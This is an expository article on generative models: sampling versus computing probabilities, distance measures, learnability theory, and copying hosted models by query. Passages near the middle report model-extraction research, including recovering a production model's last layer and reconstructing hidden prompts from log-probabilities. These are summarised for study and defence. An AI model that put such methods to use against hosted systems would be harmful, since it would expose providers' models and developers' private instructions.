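# Implicit and explicit generative models, and what each reveals to someone copying it

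## Generators, evaluators and what it means to copy a generative model

A generative model is a computer model of the distribution of some kind of data, such as photographs of faces, recordings of speech or English sentences. Developers fit the model to a large collection of examples, and it then defines a probability distribution over every possible output of that kind, including outputs nobody has seen. People can draw from this distribution, as a user does when asking an image service for a picture, or compute how probable the model makes an existing picture. Language models do both with modest computation. Other families of model do only one of these well, or neither.

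This matters to anyone who wants to copy a model without access to its files. Many commercial generators run on their owners' servers, so a copyist can only send requests and keep the responses. The interface may return outputs alone or outputs with probabilities attached. The copyist may want a model that produces similar outputs, one that computes probabilities, or one that does both. What the interface returns is a separate matter from what the copy has to do, and the theory that distinguishes them predates all of today's generators.

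### Two ways to represent a distribution

*On the Learnability of Discrete Distributions* (Kearns, Mansour and colleagues, 1994) defines two kinds of circuit for representing a distribution D over n-bit strings. A generator takes truly random bits as input and outputs each string with exactly its probability under D. An evaluator takes a string as input and outputs that string's probability under D. Either circuit counts as efficient only if its size grows polynomially with n (no faster than some fixed power of n).

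Tewari (2025) explains in *If generative AI is the answer, what is the question?* that the difference between a generator and an evaluator would disappear with unlimited computing time. Someone with a generator could run it on every possible setting of its random bits and count the share of runs that yield a given string. Someone with an evaluator could compute the probability of every string and then pick one at random according to those probabilities. Both conversions are infeasible at scale. For example, a generator with 300 random input bits has about 2 × 10^90 settings to try.

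A distribution can be learned with a generator or with an evaluator. In both cases, the learner knows the class the target belongs to (circuits of a certain type, for instance) but not which member it is, and can only request independent draws from the target. Kearns and colleagues call a class efficiently learnable with a generator if some algorithm, for any target in the class, outputs a generator within a chosen distance ε of the target. The algorithm may fail with a small probability δ, and it must run in time polynomial in n, 1/ε and 1/δ. Learning with an evaluator is defined the same way, except that the algorithm outputs an evaluator. Learning is exact when the distance is zero. *A super-polynomial quantum-classical separation for density modelling* (2022) uses nearly the same two definitions to compare quantum and classical learners.

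### Measuring how far a copy is from its original

The definition requires a distance between distributions, and several are in use. Here p(x) is the probability that the original gives an output x, and q(x) is the probability that the copy gives it.

Total variation distance is half the sum, over all outputs, of the absolute difference between p(x) and q(x). It equals the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models assign to the same set of outputs, so it ranges from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when they have no output in common. A judge who sees one output, equally likely to come from either model, can identify its source with probability at most 1/2 plus half the total variation distance.

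The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence averages a log-ratio instead, and it has a direction:

- forward: KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log [p(x)/q(x)], an average over the original's outputs
- reverse: KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) log [q(x)/p(x)], an average over the copy's outputs

With base-2 logarithms, the forward divergence is the number of extra bits per output needed to compress the original's outputs with a code designed for the copy's. The forward and reverse divergences are both zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise, but they penalize different faults. For example, the original might produce two outputs, A and B, each half the time.

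| Copy | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always produces A | infinite | 1 bit | 1/2 |
| A and B a quarter of the time each, otherwise junk the original never makes | 1 bit | infinite | 1/2 |

Forward KL divergence is infinite if the copy never produces some outputs that the original does, and reverse KL is infinite if the copy produces outputs that the original never does. Total variation distance weights both errors equally.

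Kearns and colleagues chose forward KL partly because a small value guarantees a small total variation. By the inequality they give, a forward KL of 0.01 bits keeps the total variation below 0.07. But forward KL is an average over the original's outputs, so an evaluator can pass the test and still be badly wrong about rare ones. If the original produces an output once in a million draws and the copy understates its probability a thousandfold, the error adds only about 0.00001 bits to the divergence.

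The forward direction is also what a copyist gets from the most common way of fitting a model to samples. Maximum likelihood training adjusts q so that the observed samples x₁, …, x_m are as probable as possible, which means maximising the average of log q(xᵢ). With many samples that average approaches Σ p(x) log q(x), because the samples come from p. Now split the forward divergence in two:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log p(x) − Σ p(x) log q(x)

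The first sum does not depend on the copy q, so maximizing the second sum is the same as minimizing the forward KL.

Maximum likelihood uses samples from the original and probabilities from the copy, but doesn't need the original's own probabilities. An interface that returns only finished outputs is therefore enough, provided the copy can compute log q(x) or something close to it. The reverse divergence, however, contains log p(x) at outputs the copy has produced, and a copyist with only samples from the original can't look that up directly. One workaround is to estimate the density ratio, which is how many times more probable an output is under one model than under the other.

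### Copying by query

Security researchers call this kind of copying model extraction. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, describes it as cloning a deployed model by repeatedly querying it and observing the outputs. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, instead emphasizes extracting information about a model's architecture and parameters. It also distinguishes an exact copy from a functionally equivalent one, which has different internals but performs about as well. For a generator, functional equivalence is usually what matters, since someone who wants to sell synthetic voices has little reason to care whether the weights match.

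The terms "extraction" and "distillation" are not used consistently. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts extraction by query with "traditional knowledge distillation", which it says requires direct access to the original's parameters, but it also calls the copying of commercial models "knowledge distillation attacks". Many engineers use "distillation" for any training of one model on another's outputs or probabilities, with or without the owner's permission. In that wider sense, distillation is the usual method of extraction.

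Much of the early work on copying models concerned those that classify or predict. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) traces the field to Tramèr and colleagues, who in 2016 extracted linear models, decision trees and shallow neural networks through paid prediction services with a moderate number of queries. One can test a copy of a classifier by giving both models the same input and checking whether their answers agree. This test fails for generative models, which can answer the same request differently each time. Even two perfect copies will disagree on almost every draw, so one has to compare whole distributions, which makes the choice of distance between them important.

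It also leaves room for four different undertakings, depending on what the interface returns and what the copy has to do.

| | The copy must generate | The copy must evaluate |
|---|---|---|
| Interface returns samples only | samples to generator | samples to evaluator |
| Interface also returns probabilities | probabilities to generator | probabilities to evaluator |

A firm that buys ten thousand clips from a music service and trains its own music model on them is going from samples to a generator. If it wants to rank existing recordings by how typical they are of that service, it needs an evaluator, and the same clips may or may not be enough to build one. The lower row applies where an interface reports probabilities, either for its own outputs or for outputs the user supplies. Going from probabilities to an evaluator takes more than querying the interface, because the copy has to work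 after the account is closed, including on outputs the copyist never queried.

Kearns and colleagues' learner belongs in the upper row because it receives only samples. The copy need not belong to the same family as the original. A copyist can use samples from a model that does not compute probabilities to train one that does. Those probabilities are the copy's own, and how reliably they describe the original depends on how closely the copy fits it.

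### A circuit that is easy to copy and hard to evaluate

A small example shows how much samples can reveal. Suppose a machine flips three fair coins, a, b and c, each giving 0 or 1, and outputs y₁ = a OR b and y₂ = b OR c, where OR gives 0 only when both inputs are 0. The copyist sees only the pairs (y₁, y₂), not the coin flips.

The first output is 0 in a quarter of the draws. Since a gate with k fair inputs outputs 0 with probability 1/2^k, this gate must read two inputs, and so must the other. Both outputs are 0 in 1/8 of the draws, or 1/2³, so the gates read three different inputs between them and must share one. The joint frequency would have been 1/16 if they shared no inputs and 1/4 if they shared both. In 800 draws, one shared input gives about 100 double zeros, compared with 50 for none and 200 for two, so the three cases are easy to tell apart.

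The copyist now knows how the coins are wired to the gates. The coins' names are lost, but they don't affect the outputs. The copy is exact, with a KL divergence of zero, even though it is based on noisy frequencies, because the possible frequencies are powers of one half and a rough estimate is enough to pick the right one. A simpler copy that gave each gate two inputs of its own would match the distribution of each output but miss the correlation between them, and its forward KL divergence would be about 0.07 bits.

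Kearns and colleagues prove that this works in general. Their algorithm reconstructs a circuit of n OR gates, each with at most k inputs, one gate at a time. For small groups of gates, it estimates how often all of them output 0, which gives the number of distinct inputs the group reads. It then works out the overlaps from these totals by the same kind of subtraction as above, and the overlaps determine how to connect the next gate. The running time grows roughly as n² log n for any fixed k, but very steeply with k, so the algorithm is useful mainly for gates with few inputs.

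An evaluator computes the probability of a given output. In the example, the pair (1, 1) has probability 5/8, because five of the eight settings of the three coins make both "a or b" and "b or c" true. We get this number by counting the settings that satisfy a list of conditions. A hundred coins have about 10^30 settings, and every known method of counting needs exponential work on some lists.

The class #P (pronounced "sharp P") contains problems that ask how many solutions there are, where any single solution is easy to check. A problem is #P-hard if a fast method for it would yield a fast method for everything in the class. Counting the settings that satisfy a list of "this or that" conditions is #P-hard. Kearns and colleagues use this to prove their other theorem, that computing the probability of a given output is #P-hard for some circuits with gates of three or more inputs. The third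 input works as a switch, which lets the queried output string turn individual conditions on or off. One fixed circuit of each size can therefore represent every list of conditions on its variables. No amount of preparation on that circuit will produce a small evaluator, unless complexity classes thought to be different turn out to be the same, which few expect.

Someone with a perfect copy of one of these circuits can still be unable to calculate how probable a given output is, and so can the owner. No one could run an interface that returned exact probabilities for these circuits, so withholding those probabilities doesn't protect the original.

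The theorem covers only the worst case, and some outputs' probabilities are still easy to compute. The all-zero string, for example, has probability 1/2 to the power of the number of inputs. The theorem also concerns exact probabilities, and its implications for learning are less certain. Kearns and colleagues say only that learning these circuits with an evaluator is unlikely to be feasible. NIST cites a finding by Jagielski and colleagues that even functionally equivalent extraction is NP-hard, meaning computationally prohibitive in general. The OR circuits do not contradict this finding, because they form a narrow class that the learner knows in advance, which makes them much easier to learn.

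Evaluation can be easier than generation. In *Evaluation May Be Easier Than Generation*, Naor constructed distributions for which a learner can efficiently obtain an evaluator but cannot feasibly find even an approximate generator. Tewari explains that the information needed to compute probabilities is public, while producing a new valid output requires a secret key. Someone copying such a model could therefore compute the probability of any output without being able to generate new valid ones.

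Kearns and colleagues also describe a class that, again under a cryptographic assumption, a learner can learn as a generator but not as an evaluator. The only method they found produces a copy that stores every sample the learner has seen and makes new outputs by randomly disguising old ones. They conjecture that the copy can't be made much more compact.

### Implicit and explicit models

In 1984 the statisticians Diggle and Gratton drew a related distinction between prescribed models, which specify a formula for the probability of the data, and implicit models, which specify only a random procedure that produces data. *Learning in Implicit Generative Models* (Mohamed and Lakshminarayanan, 2016) brought the terms into machine learning. "Explicit" is now the more common word for "prescribed", and it also covers models whose formula gives the probability (or the density, for continuous data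 such as images) only up to an unknown constant. Simulators in climate science and population genetics are implicit models, because their builders write a known mechanism as a program but never obtain a formula for the probability of a particular result.

The neural version passes a vector z of random numbers through a network G to get an output x = G(z). A density generally exists in principle, but computing it requires finding every z that leads to the region around x and adding up their probabilities. Mohamed and Lakshminarayanan call this intractable for the large networks of interest. The exception is an invertible network, which outputs as many numbers as it takes in. Each x then comes from exactly one z, and a textbook formula gives the density.

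Most generators a copyist is likely to meet belong to five families. Autoregressive models, which include nearly all large language models, produce an output piece by piece. Normalizing flows are the invertible networks just described. Generative adversarial networks (GANs) train a generator against a second network, which is trained to distinguish the generator's outputs from real data. Energy-based models assign each output a number that determines its probability relative to other outputs. Diffusion models start from noise and remove it gradually.

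| Family | Drawing a sample | Computing a probability or density |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | moderate: one step per piece, in order | cheap and exact |
| Normalizing flow | usually cheap: one pass | cheap and exact, given suitable layers |
| GAN | cheap: one pass | no efficient method in general |
| Energy-based | costly, sometimes infeasible | relative values cheap, absolute values usually out of reach |
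| Diffusion | costly: many denoising steps | a bound, or an estimate at extra cost |

Tewari's survey supports most of the table's entries but omits energy-based models. It also calls recovering the density from a diffusion model "typically intractable", which is a stronger claim than the table makes and too strong if an estimate is enough.

An explicit model does not always let us evaluate the probability of a given output, and some implicit models do. The OR circuit is implicit because its definition is a procedure, and it is hard to evaluate. If parity gates, which output 1 when an odd number of their inputs are 1, replace the OR gates, the definition is still a procedure, but a short calculation turns it into an evaluator. Kearns and colleagues show that each output bit is then either a fresh coin flip or fixed by earlier bits. A string that respects the fixed bits has probability (1/2)^k,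 where k is the number of coin-flip bits, and any other string has probability zero.

An energy-based model is explicit because it comes with a formula, but the formula gives only an unnormalised density. To turn its values into probabilities, one must divide them by the partition function, which is their sum over all possible outputs. For an output made of 100 binary variables, that sum has about 10^30 terms. The formula also does not include a method for drawing samples. One can use it to compare how probable two given outputs are, but finding probable outputs is a separate search problem.

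That search can be infeasible even for Ising models, which are among the simplest energy-based models and which Risteski and Vuong (2026) studied in *A computational phase transition for learning-to-sample from Ising models*. An Ising model has N variables, each +1 or −1, and weights each configuration by a formula built from pairwise interactions and a separate pull on each variable. When the interactions are weaker than a threshold the paper defines, efficient algorithms can learn to sample from the model. Just past that threshold, Risteski and Vuong construct models for which no efficient algorithm can reliably learn to produce fresh typical samples, given a standard cryptographic assumption. This holds even if the learner receives every parameter of the model and a polynomial number of genuine samples. Any efficient attempt either repeats its training samples, after a simple transformation,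 or produces configurations that the true model would almost never generate.

The parameters of these same models are easy to learn from samples, so a copyist could recover the whole formula from outputs and still be unable to make a new one. This is the reverse of the OR-gate case. Risteski and Vuong deliberately built their hard cases by hiding a digital signature scheme inside the interactions, and a neural energy-based model trained on photographs may well be easier to sample from. But their construction shows that knowing a model's formula does not, in general, guarantee that anyone can run it.

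## Exact probabilities in autoregressive models and normalizing flows

Of the five families, only autoregressive models and normalizing flows allow both sampling and exact calculation of probabilities. Those probabilities are exact for the trained model, but a commercial system usually adds further steps before returning output to the customer, which the probabilities may not reflect.

### The chain rule

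A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a whole sequence is a product of next-token probabilities:

p(x₁, …, x_n) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(x_n | x₁, …, x_{n−1})

The vertical bar means "given". At each position, the network outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary. These probabilities add up to 1, so there is no partition function to compute.

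Suppose a model answers a question with "Not today" and then produces the marker that ends the reply. It gives "Not" a probability of 0.5, "today" a probability of 0.2 after "Not", and the end marker a probability of 0.1 after both words. The probability of the reply is the product of all three, 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.01. Leaving out the end marker would give 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, which is the probability that a reply begins with these two words.

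In practice people add logarithms instead of multiplying probabilities. In base 2, the three tokens contribute 1, 2.32 and 3.32 bits, totaling 6.64. A 500-token text that averages 3 bits per token has a probability of 2 to the power −1,500. That is too small for a computer's ordinary number format, but the total of 1,500 bits is easy to store and compare.

Evaluating an existing text is quick because all of its tokens are already available, so the network can produce every next-token list in one pass. For this to be valid, the prediction for each token must depend only on the tokens before it. *Deep Generative Modelling* (Bond-Taylor, Leach and colleagues, 2021) describes how a fixed mask on the network's connections removes all other dependencies, so the network can compute the conditional probabilities in parallel.

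An autoregressive model can evaluate the probability of a finished reply in one step, but it has to sample a reply one token at a time. The probabilities for the second token depend on which first token was drawn, so the system has to draw a token, feed it back in and run the network again. Sampling a 1,000-token reply therefore takes 1,000 steps. Systems store intermediate results to avoid repeating work, which keeps the total arithmetic similar to that of evaluation, but the sampling steps still have to run one after another.

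### Where a deployed text system departs from the formula

The chain rule gives the probability of a sequence of tokens, but several sequences can spell the same text. The word "today" might be a single token, or "to" followed by "day". The probability of the text is the sum of the probabilities of all the token sequences that spell it. If the usual sequence has probability 0.0100 and the only alternative has 0.0004, the text has probability 0.0104. Someone who receives plain text and scores only the usual split gets a lower bound, often a close one. The exact sum is impractical to compute for long texts, since a text with 100 places where the split could go either way has about 10^30 token sequences. These sequences can't easily be merged, because the network's later predictions depend on how the earlier words were split.

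Temperature and truncation change the distribution the system samples from. A temperature T raises each next-token probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. Truncation sets the probabilities of the least likely tokens to zero and rescales the rest.

| Token | Model's probability | After temperature 0.5 | After truncation to the top two |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.625 |
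| B | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.375 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0 |

Under truncation, a reply containing C at this position has probability zero in the deployed system, although the model itself gives C a probability of one in five. The owner can correct for this by multiplying the adjusted probabilities instead of the original ones. An outsider needs to know the settings and whether any probabilities the interface reports are from before or after the adjustment. To rescale exactly for temperature, the outsider also needs the probability of every token. A short list of the most likely tokens usually works well at low temperatures, which shrink the contribution of the others, but less well at high temperatures.

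Hidden reasoning causes a larger departure. Many language models now write a long working text before they answer, and the provider returns only the answer. The answer's probability is then a sum over every reasoning text that could have come first:

p(answer | question) = Σ p(reasoning | question) × p(answer | question, reasoning)

A model might have only two possible reasoning texts before its answer. The first has probability 0.7 and leads to a particular answer 90% of the time, and the second has probability 0.3 and leads to that answer 20% of the time. The answer's total probability is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. An interface that reported the probability of the answer's own tokens would give 0.9 or 0.2, depending on which reasoning text the model wrote in that run.

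Real reasoning texts are too numerous to list. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security research on hosted language models, cites a finding that hidden tokens often outnumber answer tokens by more than ten to one. The owner can estimate the sum by drawing many reasoning texts and averaging the answer's probability after each. The estimate is good for common answers, but it can be badly wrong for an answer that mostly follows reasoning the sample misses. Like the OR-gate circuits of Kearns and colleagues, a reasoning model is easy to run, but computing the exact probability of a visible answer is impractical.

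Smaller discrepancies remain even when the tokens, settings and reasoning are all available. The same model can return slightly different probabilities depending on the hardware, the low-level software and which other requests the server is processing. Zhou and colleagues cite work by Cai and colleagues in which this variation interfered with attempts to use log-probabilities to check which model a provider was running.

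Using the published weights does not always solve the problem either. The survey also cites a mid-2024 audit in which Gao and colleagues tested nine commercial hosts of four Llama models, whose weights Meta had released. At 11 of the 31 endpoints, the outputs followed a different distribution from that of Meta's reference weights. Someone who used the published weights to evaluate text from one of those endpoints would have computed exact probabilities for the wrong model.

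### Probabilities of codec tokens

Autoregressive models can generate images and sound as well as text. Early versions predicted the raw data directly. PixelCNN, for example, gives a probability for each pixel value given the earlier ones, and WaveNet does the same for the amplitude values of an audio recording. Both can compute the exact probability of a raw image or recording, at least when its values are rounded to a fixed set of levels. They are slow to sample from because they generate values one at a time. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels contains 196,608 values, and one second of audio at a modest recording rate contains 16,000.

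Newer systems often shorten the sequence with a codec, a pair of networks that convert an image or recording into tokens and back. The autoregressive model is trained only on the tokens, so it assigns probabilities to token sequences. Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Normalizing Flows with Iterative Denoising* that this conversion discards information and can reduce fidelity.

Using a codec also changes which probabilities one can evaluate. Suppose a codec represents an image with 1,024 tokens, each taking one of 16,384 values. With a fixed decoder, the system can produce at most 2^14,336 different pictures, while there are 2^1,572,864 possible 8-bit colour images of 256 by 256 pixels. Almost every image, including almost every real photograph, therefore has an exact probability of zero under the system, because the system can never output it. To get a more useful number, people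 encode the photograph and evaluate the probability of the resulting token sequence, which decodes to a picture resembling the photograph.

An outsider who has only the finished picture needs the encoder to turn it into tokens and compute their probability, and the provider may keep the encoder private. The encoder might also return different tokens from those that produced the picture, because decoding and re-encoding does not always return the same sequence. The computed probability can then differ from that of the tokens the system drew.

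### Which interfaces return probabilities

Commercial interfaces that report probabilities usually give the log-probability of each generated token and of a few likely alternatives at the same position. In 2025, OpenAI's chat interface could return up to 20 alternatives per position for models such as GPT-4o, but not for its reasoning models. Google offered a similar option for some Gemini models, and Anthropic's interface for Claude returned no token probabilities. Providers change these options as they replace models, so these details may not hold for a particular model in late 2026. Anyone with suitable hardware can run a model with openly released weights and read the probability of every possible next token at each position.

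An interface that reports probabilities for only a short list of possible next tokens cannot give the probability of every text. If it lets the user write the beginning of the model's reply, the user can find the probability of a chosen text one token at a time, by submitting the beginning, reading the probability of the next token, adding that token and repeating. A 500-token text takes 500 requests. The method fails if the next token is missing from the list, which is most likely to happen with unusual texts.

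Even so, one reported probability replaces many samples. A user would have to repeat a request around 1,600 times to estimate a next-token probability of 0.2 to within about 0.01 from outputs alone. Reported probabilities can therefore make training a copy more efficient, and there are specific methods for using them this way.

Users can also learn about a model's internals from its log-probabilities. The last layer of a language model converts an internal list of perhaps 4,000 numbers into one number for each of perhaps 100,000 tokens. The output lists therefore all lie in a space of about 4,000 dimensions, however many requests a user makes. Zhou and colleagues describe work by Finlayson and colleagues, who used this fact to infer the size of the internal list and to detect when a provider had updated a model.

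Carlini and colleagues went further and recovered the last layer of production models at OpenAI. According to the survey, the attack cost less than $20, and the team estimated that it would cost less than $2,000 for the larger gpt-3.5-turbo. The layer is only a small part of the model, so recovering it did not produce a working copy. The attacks relied on reported log-probabilities or on a setting that let users raise or lower the chance of chosen tokens, and providers later restricted both features.

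Next-token probabilities also carry information about the preceding text. The survey cites Morris and colleagues, who reconstructed prompts from the list of next-token probabilities alone. Private instructions that a developer puts before a user's request could be recovered this way. The evidence that these probabilities reveal training data is weaker. Researchers have used log-probabilities to guess whether a document was in a model's training set, but a large evaluation covered by the survey found such guesses barely better than chance for the huge collections used in initial training. The smaller datasets that customers supply to adapt a model are at greater risk.

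### The change-of-variables formula

Images and sound are easier to treat as continuous numbers than as tokens, so flows give densities instead of probabilities. A flow transforms random numbers z, usually from a standard normal distribution, into an output x. The formula for the density of x requires this transformation to be invertible.

In a simple example, z is a single number drawn from a standard normal distribution, and x = 2z. The density of z at 0 is 0.399. Doubling every value spreads the same total probability over twice the length, so the density of x at 0 is 0.399/2 ≈ 0.199. At x = 2, which comes from z = 1, it is 0.242/2 = 0.121.

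For outputs with many numbers, write f for the function that turns x back into z. Then

p(x) = p_z(f(x)) × |det ∂f/∂x|

The first factor is the density of the random numbers that produce x. The second, the absolute value of a determinant, measures how much f expands or shrinks a small volume around x. In the example, f halves lengths, so this factor is 1/2.

A density can be greater than 1. With x = z/1,000, the density at 0 is 399, because nearly all the probability lies in a very short interval. The value also depends on the units, so the log-density of one image means little by itself. One can usefully compare the log-densities of two outputs under the same flow, or of one output under two flows that use the same units.

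The formula is practical only if the determinant is quick to compute. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 numbers, so ∂f/∂x is a matrix with about 151 million entries, and computing the determinant of a general matrix that size takes on the order of a trillion operations. Designers avoid this by choosing transformations for which the matrix is triangular, with all zeros on one side of the diagonal. The determinant is then the product of the diagonal entries.

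A coupling layer, one of the designs that Bond-Taylor and colleagues review, splits its input into two halves. It leaves the first half unchanged and uses it to compute a scale and a shift for each number in the second half. The network that computes them can be arbitrarily complex, because inverting the layer doesn't require inverting the network. To undo the layer, one computes the same scales and shifts from the first half and reverses them. Both directions take one pass. But each layer can make only a simple change, so a good model needs many of them.

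### Quick to evaluate or quick to sample

An autoregressive flow makes each layer more expressive by letting every number depend on all the earlier ones. As a result, either sampling or computing the probability of a given input has to be done one number at a time, and the designer chooses which.

In a masked autoregressive flow, the shift μ and scale σ for each number depend on the earlier outputs:

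z_i = (x_i − μ(x₁, …, x_{i−1})) / σ(x₁, …, x_{i−1})

Given a complete x, a masked network computes every μ and σ in one pass, as in a language model. For example, if x₁ = z₁ and x₂ has shift x₁ and scale 0.5, the output (1, 1.5) comes from z₁ = 1 and z₂ = (1.5 − 1)/0.5 = 1. Its density is 0.242 × 0.242 / 0.5 = 0.117. Samples have to be computed one number at a time, in order, because each new shift and scale depends on the earlier outputs.

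An inverse autoregressive flow makes the shifts and scales depend on the earlier random numbers instead:

x_i = μ(z₁, …, z_{i−1}) + σ(z₁, …, z_{i−1}) × z_i

All the random numbers are available at the start, so the flow produces the whole output in one pass. Evaluating an image or recording that the flow didn't generate is slow, because one has to recover z₁, use it to recover z₂, and so on to the end.

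| | Evaluate an outside example | Draw a sample | Evaluate the flow's own new sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coupling flow | one pass | one pass | cheap |
| Masked autoregressive flow | one pass | sequential | cheap |
| Inverse autoregressive flow | sequential | one pass | cheap |

The last column matters because an inverse flow already has the z behind anything it has just generated, so computing the density takes little extra computation. Maximum likelihood training needs the densities of outside examples, which suits a masked flow. A training method that evaluates only the flow's own samples can use an inverse flow. *Distilling Normalizing Flows* (Walton, Klyukin et al., 2025) gives the example of speech researchers who trained an inverse flow to match the slow WaveNet model, producing a generator that runs in parallel.

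Someone who holds an inverse flow can compute the exact density of an outside recording, although the calculation is sequential and slow. A generator with no usable density formula doesn't give them this option.

Recent image flows are mostly slow to sample from. *Normalizing Flows are Capable Generative Models* (2024) introduced TARFlow, a stack of masked autoregressive flows that uses the same kind of network as a language model and works on small patches of an image. Successive layers go through the patches in opposite orders, so information can travel both ways. Chen and colleagues built an improved version, iTARFlow, which cuts each image into 1,024 patches and passes it through four large blocks. Computing an image's probability takes one parallel pass through the blocks, but sampling has to undo each block patch by patch, which takes about 4,000 sequential steps.

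*Bidirectional Normalizing Flow* (2025) instead pairs a TARFlow model with a separate network for the reverse direction, which can have a faster design because it does not have to be the exact inverse of the TARFlow model. But the samples then come from the reverse network and the densities from the TARFlow model, so the densities describe the samples only as well as the two networks match.

### Likelihoods and image quality since 2024

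Researchers report the likelihood of image models in bits per dimension. *Image Generation Models* (2026) defines this as the negative log-likelihood of an image, converted to bits and divided by the number of values in the image, so lower is better. On ImageNet images of 64 by 64 pixels, Flow++, the best-known flow of 2019, reached 3.69, and TARFlow reached 2.99. An image of this size has 12,288 values, so the improvement of 0.70 adds up to about 8,600 bits per image.

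A model with a better likelihood can produce worse pictures. In figures that Bond-Taylor and colleagues collected for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images, a version of PixelCNN had a better likelihood than the flow Glow, at 3.03 bits per dimension against 3.35. But its pictures were worse by the usual measure, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), at 65.9 against 46.0. FID compares the statistics of generated and real images inside an image-recognition network. Lower values are better for both measures.

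TARFlow's good likelihood and good images come from different training settings. *Normalizing Flows are Capable Generative Models* reports that the noise setting that produced the figure of 2.99 gave no sensible samples. The models that generate good images were trained on images with more noise added.

Some noise is necessary in any case, because pixel values are whole numbers. Without noise, a continuous model can increase its density without limit by placing ever narrower spikes on those values, as in the x = z/1,000 example, and learn nothing useful about images. Older flows added just enough noise to fill the gaps between whole numbers. Chen and colleagues found that larger amounts improve the overall structure of the generated images, while small amounts give rich texture but poor structure and make training unstable.

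A flow trained on noisy images generates noisy images, so a further step has to remove the noise. TARFlow uses the score function, which is the gradient of the log-density with respect to the output and indicates the direction in which the density rises fastest. For noise with standard deviation σ, the step is

cleaned x = noisy x + σ² × score function at noisy x

The cleaned image is an average of the clean images that could have led to the noisy one, so heavy noise leaves the result blurred. iTARFlow is a single model trained at many noise levels, and it removes the noise in several small steps. Five steps were enough for good-looking images, and ten gave the best measured quality. In one comparison on 64-pixel images, replacing TARFlow's single step with this procedure improved the FID from 5.22 to 2.08.

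The flow's density applies to the noisy image rather than the cleaned one. For example, suppose the clean data are single numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution and the noise has standard deviation 0.5. The noisy data then have variance 1.25, and the cleaning step multiplies each value by 0.8, which reduces the variance to 0.8.

| Distribution | Variance | Density at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean data | 1.00 | 0.399 |
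| Noisy data, which the flow models | 1.25 | 0.357 |
| Output after cleaning | 0.80 | 0.446 |

In this example, one can correct for the cleaning because it only rescales the values. For a large network, the correction would require computing another enormous determinant, and the cleaning step may send two noisy images to the same clean one. *Normalizing Flow Maps* (Ruscio, Hitge and colleagues, 2026) concludes that flows trained in this way do not provide likelihoods for clean samples. Anyone who receives only the cleaned image lacks the noisy version that the density formula requires.

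Image quality has improved quickly with this approach. On 64-pixel ImageNet, Chen and colleagues report an FID of 2.66 for TARFlow and 1.68 for iTARFlow, while EDM, a strong diffusion model from 2022, has 1.55. The 256-pixel figures below come from their comparison, except those for SimFlow and SRC-Flow, which come from *SRC-Flow* (2026).

| Model | What the model generates | FID at 256 pixels |
|---|---|---|
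| TARFlow | pixels | 5.56 |
| FARMER | pixels | 3.60 |
| iTARFlow | pixels | 3.32 |
| STARFlow | compressed codes | 2.40 |
| iTARFlow, compressed version | compressed codes | 2.32 |
| SimFlow | compressed codes | 1.91 |
| SRC-Flow | compressed codes | 1.65 |
| SiD2, a diffusion model | pixels | 1.38 |

These comparisons are approximate. *SRC-Flow* lists TARFlow at 4.69, but Chen and colleagues give that figure for the pixel version of STARFlow. Ruscio and colleagues could not reproduce TARFlow's published result at 64 pixels. Their own iTARFlow, which has about a third as many parameters as Chen and colleagues' smallest model, reached only 4.89. Some iTARFlow images also have visible faults, such as entirely black backgrounds or a distorted bottom-right corner, where the model generates its first patch with no earlier patches to condition on.

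The flows with the best results at 256 pixels generate compressed codes, which a separate decoder turns into pictures. Their densities are therefore for the codes, not the pictures, a limitation they share with autoregressive models of codec tokens. Most of the good results also depend on guidance, which exaggerates the difference between the model's predictions with and without the requested category. Guidance makes images more typical of their category, and it changes the distribution of the samples much as temperature does for text. Only the unguided samples follow the flow's trained distribution, and they are clearly worse. Without guidance, SRC-Flow's FID rises from 1.65 to 8.40.

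Training directly on clean images keeps the density exact but produces much worse images. When Ruscio and colleagues trained iTARFlow on CIFAR-10 without the usual added noise, its FID rose from 6.55 to 40.8. Their alternative, normalizing flow maps, trains a single invertible network to go from pure noise to images at any noise level, including zero. One pass then gives a clean image and its exact density.

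One version of their method reached an FID of 4.59 on 64-pixel ImageNet and remained invertible. Another reached 3.60 but was not invertible in that form. Although its equations have an exact inverse, rounding errors can prevent the network from recovering the original z. On CIFAR-10, the researchers kept this version invertible by gradually reducing the noise during training and using higher-precision arithmetic. Exact densities for clean images are therefore possible, but in these experiments they came with some loss of image quality.

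Some scientific uses require exact densities. To study a molecule at equilibrium, researchers can draw possible shapes from a flow and weight each one by its physical probability, known up to a constant, divided by the flow's density. Errors in the density therefore cause errors in the weights. *Bridging Stochastic Flow Maps and Boltzmann Generators with Normalizing Flows* (2026) omits STARFlow's compression step because an autoencoder would make the log-probabilities inexact. When Ruscio and colleagues applied their invertible version to chignolin, a chain of ten amino acids, the distance between the sampled and reference energy distributions was 3.42, compared with 10.82 for an earlier flow trained by maximum likelihood.

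## Generative adversarial networks and what their samples give away

Unlike a normalizing flow, the generator in a GAN doesn't have to be invertible, so it can be any network that turns random numbers into an output. As a result, there is no practical way to compute the density of its outputs, and someone who copies a GAN by querying it has only samples to work with. Experiments from 2021 show that samples can be enough for a close copy.

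### Why the density has no usable formula

A generator x = G(z) always gives the same output for the same z, so all the variety in its outputs comes from the random numbers in z.

Suppose z is one number drawn from a standard normal distribution and x = z². Both z = 1 and z = −1 give x = 1, so both contribute to the density of x there. The density of z is 0.242 at each of these points, and squaring stretches lengths near them by a factor of 2, so the density of x at 1 is 0.242/2 + 0.242/2 = 0.242. This calculation is easy because we can list both values of z, but listing all the inputs that produce a given output is not feasible for a deep network.

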